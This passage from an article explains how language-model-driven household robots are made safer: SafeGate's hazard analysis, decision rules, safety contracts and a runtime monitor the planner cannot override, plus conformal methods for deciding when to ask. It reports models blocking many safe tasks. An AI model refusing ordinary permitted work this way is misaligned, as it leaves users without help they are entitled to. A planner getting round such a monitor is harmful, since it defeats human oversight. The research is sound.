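| Task | Coffee can scald | The robot may startle someone holding a hot drink | The robot may not be able to keep an open cup level | The coffee is still hot after the robot leaves |
| Environment | A toy on the floor could cause a spill | The robot has to enter a bedroom | The door is closed and the robot's gripper is full | The only free table is within a toddler's reach |
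| User | The daughter may be four years old | She may be afraid of the robot | She may be unable to take the cup from the gripper | She may fall asleep beside a full cup |

Most of the bottom row depends on facts the robot may not have, such as a daughter's age. SafeGate therefore instructs the model to flag unknown facts about the user instead of treating them as harmless, and to mark which ones are critical to the decision. For each hazard, the model also records how it could cause harm, how severe it is, whether the robot can prevent it, and a confidence level.

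### From hazards to a decision

SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that contains conditions for preventing that kind of harm. The team wrote the first templates by hand. A fixed list of rules makes the decision, and the first rule that applies wins:

1. Refuse if the robot cannot prevent a severe hazard, such as the one created by throwing a knife at a person.
2. Ask if it is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
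3. Hold the task if a hazard has no template, and ask the user to create one.
4. Ask if a critical fact is missing.
5. Ask if the model is unsure about a hazard of the highest severity.
6. Otherwise, go ahead.

The fourth rule would probably apply to the coffee, and the robot would ask how old the daughter is. SafeGate can then repeat the analysis with the answer.

The rules always give the same decision for the same inputs, which makes them easy to audit. But the inputs come from a language model, and a single label can change the decision. If the robot cannot prevent a hazard, SafeGate refuses the task when the model rates the severity "high", but may allow it when the rating is "moderate". The third rule also has a practical weakness, because it requires a householder to write safety conditions for a danger that the engineers did not cover.

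### Contracts that the robot must keep

When SafeGate authorises a task, it combines the matching templates into a task safety contract. The contract has three kinds of condition, which for the coffee might be:

- an *invariant*, which must hold throughout: the cup is upright;
- a *guard*, which must hold before a particular action: an adult has hold of the cup before the robot lets go;
- an *abort condition*, which stops the task: a child comes within a metre of the cup.

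The planner receives these conditions along with the request. A verification program then steps through the finished plan, works out the state after each action and checks it against the contract. If the plan still breaks a condition after a set number of repair attempts, SafeGate rejects the task. During execution, a monitor checks the conditions before and after every action. It halts the robot at the first violation and blocks all further actions, so the planner cannot override it.

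However, halting is not always safe. A robot that stops permanently after lighting a burner leaves it on, and one that stops while holding hot coffee may leave the cup above the child. In tasks like these, the robot needs a safe way to end the task as well as a reason to stop.

Checking every step is still worthwhile, because language models are better at recognising a dangerous action than at avoiding dangers throughout a long plan. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *CAPSafe*, a test of nine models. The first part contains 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected more than a fifth of the safe ones. In the second part, the models had to plan 243 household tasks in scenes averaging 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, such as a metal spoon in the microwave. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19%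 of these tasks safely, and every other model completed fewer than 65% safely. The models worked from perfect written descriptions of each scene, so faulty perception cannot explain the failures.

The number of hazards probably explains much of the difference. If a planner avoids each of 12 hazards 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it avoids all 12 in 54% of tasks. To reach 78%, it has to avoid each one about 98% of the time.

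More than half of the hazards in these scenes arise after the task, for example when the robot leaves the fridge open or the stove on. A contract can easily miss these. "The stove is off" cannot be an invariant for a robot that has to cook, so someone would have to attach it as a guard to the robot's last action, such as leaving the kitchen.

### Missed hazards and wrong refusals

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decisions on 230 synthetic commands that experts had labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models that each made the decision from a single prompt, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against safety constraints and cannot ask questions.

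| Method | Unsafe tasks allowed, of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, of 83 | Share of ambiguous tasks on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 0 | 40 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 0 | 73 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | – |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | – |

SafeGate was the only method that blocked every unsafe task and still allowed more than 90% of the safe ones. Of the six safe tasks it blocked, it asked a question about four and refused two. With no misses in 100 tasks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

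SafeGate runs on GPT-4o, so the first two rows show what its matrix, templates and rules add to the same model. GPT-4o alone had already blocked all 100 unsafe tasks, so the additions could not improve on that, but they raised the number of safe tasks allowed from 43 to 77. This matters because people will soon switch off a robot that questions or refuses half of their ordinary requests.

SafeGate did less well in the last column, which covers 46 ambiguous tasks where the right response was to ask. SafeGate asked on 13 of them, and plain GPT-4o on 42. SafeGate either allowed or refused the other 33, and the published figures do not show how many it allowed. Obi and colleagues say that it resolved some of the ambiguities by reasoning, but that its deferral needs more work. Some of those tasks could have been dangerous, for example if they involved an unidentified bottle. The zero in the first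 column covers only the tasks that the experts had labelled unsafe.

The team also ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, where SafeGate allowed none and RoboGuard allowed 28. SELP allowed all ten scenarios that lacked critical information, because it derives its constraints from the command and cannot detect what the command leaves out. However, because every scenario was hazardous, a robot that refused everything would have matched SafeGate. The tests with a real robot produced only qualitative results.

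### Using past mistakes to decide when to ask

SafeGate asks for clarification when a language model marks a missing fact as critical, but nobody has measured how often that label is right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead uses past mistakes to set the threshold for asking. It turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist with a chosen chance of containing the correct option. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robot planning in *Robots That Ask For Help* and called the resulting method KnowNo.

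In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. For the robot to decide which options are too unlikely to consider, the engineers need calibration tasks, which are example tasks with known correct answers. The error score of a calibration task is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

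With *N* calibration tasks and a target of 1 − *ε*, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest error score, where

*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up.

For 99 tasks and a target of 90%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that this score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If exactly one option remains, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks:

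| Request | Probabilities | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl 0.55, metal bowl 0.30, others 0.15 in total | 2 | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl 0.92, others 0.08 in total | 1 | Goes ahead |
| "Put that thing away" | Five options at 0.20 each | 0 | Asks |

The method works when the new task comes from the same source as the 99 calibration tasks, because its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the scores. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the correct option stays on the shortlist.

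This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated. If the model is often confident and wrong, many calibration tasks will have high error scores, the cut-off will rise, and the robot will keep more options and ask more often. A higher target also raises the cut-off. With 99 calibration tasks, the cut-off for a 95% target is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the robot keeps any option with a probability of 0.10 or more. For a 99% target, the cut-off is the largest score, and any higher target needs more calibration tasks.

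Ren and colleagues give a task with several steps the error score of its worst step. The target then applies to the whole plan, whereas the warehouse robot's guarantee covered only one trip between neighbouring waypoints.

### How often the robots succeed, and how often they ask

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, aiming for a correct plan in 85% of trials. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. It completed 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62% of trials and completed 51% of the tasks. With a simpler rule, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, the robot had to ask for help in 81% of trials to choose correct plans as often as it did with KnowNo. In a longer task, sorting toy food, the target was 75%.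 A robot using KnowNo had a correct plan in 76% of those trials but asked for help in 92%.

Many owners would find it easier to do the job themselves than to answer that many questions. Later researchers have therefore tried to make the robot ask fewer questions and ask them at the right times.

A robot can meet its target by asking about everything, so a good success rate does not show that it can recognise an ambiguous request. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with *AmbiK*, a set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. Each pair has an ambiguous version and a clear version of a task. For example, in one the robot must pour coffee into "a mug" when there are two, and in the other the mug is specified. The tests also cover common sense, since a robot should ask which mug its owner prefers but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two other conformal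 methods usually either never asked or always asked. Simply prompting the model to say whether it was certain gave more accurate results in most cases. The team also repeated the experiment on KnowNo's own, simpler tasks and got results consistent with the original, with a success rate of 79% and a help rate of 80%. The models they used, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing ambiguous tasks from clear ones.

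Training can reduce how often a robot asks for help. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to put less probability on the strongest wrong option when that option would stay on the shortlist with the right one. They tested it in a simulated grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys, with a target of 95%. Before training, the model was so often confident and wrong that the robot had to ask at every step. After ordinary training it asked at 12.7% of steps, and after the new training at 9.7%. In both cases it completed 98.7% of missions correctly. It finished about half of the missions without help after the new training, and 41% after ordinary training. The grid has only six actions, though, so these help rates are not comparable with those from a real kitchen.

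Sometimes the robot understands the request but cannot carry it out, so asking about the request is useless. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address this in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has a language model compare the predictions with the request. The options also include "none of the above". If one movement remains after the conformal cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements by remote control, and learns from the correction.

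The method was set to keep the correct options on the shortlist 85% of the time, and it did so at about that rate in simulation and in two tasks with a real arm. In one of these tasks, placing a cup in a bin, people had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps with this method. That compares with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. However, each task had only 40 test cases, so a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

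One of their instructions was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". When all the sampled movements led to the right-hand hole, the language model tended to accept one of them, even though the user might have been left-handed. The team improved the model's probabilities by first having it list the instruction's possible meanings and how likely each was. SafeGate's instruction to flag unknown facts about the user serves a similar purpose.

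### What a 90% target promises

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that KnowNo's conformal prediction guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all tasks, not for each kind of task. If 80% of requests are clear and the shortlist keeps the correct option for 98% of them, the robot meets a 90% target even if the shortlist keeps the correct option for only 58% of the remaining, ambiguous requests.

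The basic guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration tasks the engineers might have collected. With any one set of 99 tasks, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with an unlucky set it could be 84%. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a stricter cut-off so that their target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

A new home may break the assumption that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. If unfamiliar appliances make the model less accurate, the correct option will fall below the old cut-off more often, and the robot will not detect this. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) found that conformal prediction missed a 90% target in nearly all of its tests, most of which used conditions unlike those in the calibration data.

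Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results when their robot switched from balls and keys to traffic cones and toy cars. Without new calibration, it still completed 98.1% of 80 missions. But the new grid was smaller and the four kinds of task were the same, so this was a much milder change than a move to another family's kitchen. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) adjusts the cut-off using unlabelled examples from the new setting. In tests on images, this recovered some of the lost reliability but produced longer shortlists, which for a robot would mean more questions. Collecting new calibration tasks in each home would be safer, but labelling 400 examples took Ren's team 1.5 to 4 hours.

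A shortlist also cannot contain an action that the model did not generate. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", helps if it stays on the shortlist, because the user can then supply the missing action. If the model gives 0.90 to a wrong action and 0.04 to the fifth option, the robot carries out the wrong action. Such cases count towards the permitted 10% error rate, provided that the calibration tasks contain a similar share of them.

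The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, but the remote worker in Austin did not. If a robot asks about two thirds of its tasks and people give a wrong answer 5% of the time, its success rate falls by about 3 percentage points. Easier questions should reduce such errors. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a robot that asks about the visible feature that best separates the candidates. If there are four equally likely mugs, of which one is red and two are tall, height is a better question than colour because it always leaves two candidates, while colour leaves three candidates three times out of four. But people may disagree about what counts as tall, so the method also takes into account how easy a question is to answer. The robot identified the right object in 88.5% of cases on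 a set of 120 scenes.

Finally, the method measures only whether the robot has understood the request. For "put the metal bowl in the microwave", a good model might give the requested action a probability of 0.97. Only one option remains, so the robot goes ahead without asking. A system that relied on conformal prediction alone would be least likely to ask about clear instructions, even dangerous ones, so it also needs a check like SafeGate's.

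Even for ambiguous requests, a single target allows the same error rate for medicines as for mugs, though choosing the wrong medicine one time in ten could kill someone and choosing the wrong mug that often is only a nuisance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends separate calibration for decisions whose failures differ in severity. A household robot would then need a separate set of calibration tasks for medicines, which would have to be much larger because a target of 99.9% needs at least 999 tasks.

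### Can a language model find what another one overlooked?

In SafeGate, one language model (the analyst) looks for hazards and another (the planner) may write the plan. If both were trained on similar text, both may lack the same fact, such as that a particular houseplant is poisonous to cats. Suppose the planner misses a danger in one request out of 20, and the analyst misses one danger in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss a danger in one request out of 200. If the analyst misses half of the dangers that the planner missed, both miss a danger in one request out of 40.

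SafeGate's test results do not settle how serious this problem is. Plain GPT-4o blocked all 100 unsafe tasks, so the test contained no hazard that the model missed.

Engineers who use language models for conventional hazard analysis face the same objection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) responds to it. The paper describes a tool that drafts an STPA, the search for unsafe commands explained in the first section, and treats the tool itself as a possible source of hazards, because it may cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a requirement too vague to test. The design relies on four safeguards.

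First, the software creates an empty entry for each of the four ways each command can be unsafe, and the model has to fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. This requirement prevents the model from skipping a category, but a model with no information about the houseplant will still fill in the entry without mentioning the plant. SafeGate's matrix works similarly.

Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links between hazards and requirements. They catch badly written entries more easily than false ones.

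Third, several models can analyse the same system, and the tool compares their results. This helps most when the models miss different things, which is hard to establish when they share much of their training text. Comparing the results is also difficult. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement because the models had used different names for the same components.

The fourth safeguard is human review. An engineer can read a draft analysis before anyone builds the machine, but nobody can review each request to a household robot while the user waits. SafeGate partly makes up for this with hand-written templates, which contain human knowledge about how to prevent a hazard once the model has identified it.

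Evidence from Tetteh and colleagues suggests that a better model helps. They had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the results. A pair of strong models covered 26, and a weaker pair covered 15. The count is limited because it relies on matching words and because the team had derived some of the principles with the same kind of analysis. It shows that stronger models reproduce more of a known list, but it can't detect a principle that both the analysis and the list missed.

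A direct test of how often the planner and the analyst miss the same dangers would need examples from outside the models. Nurses, parents and firefighters could write requests based on accidents they have seen, and researchers could keep those for which the planner produces a dangerous plan. The share of these that the analyst also misses would measure the overlap. Hospital records of burns, falls and poisonings at home could supply many more examples, and engineers could write new templates for those that both models missed.
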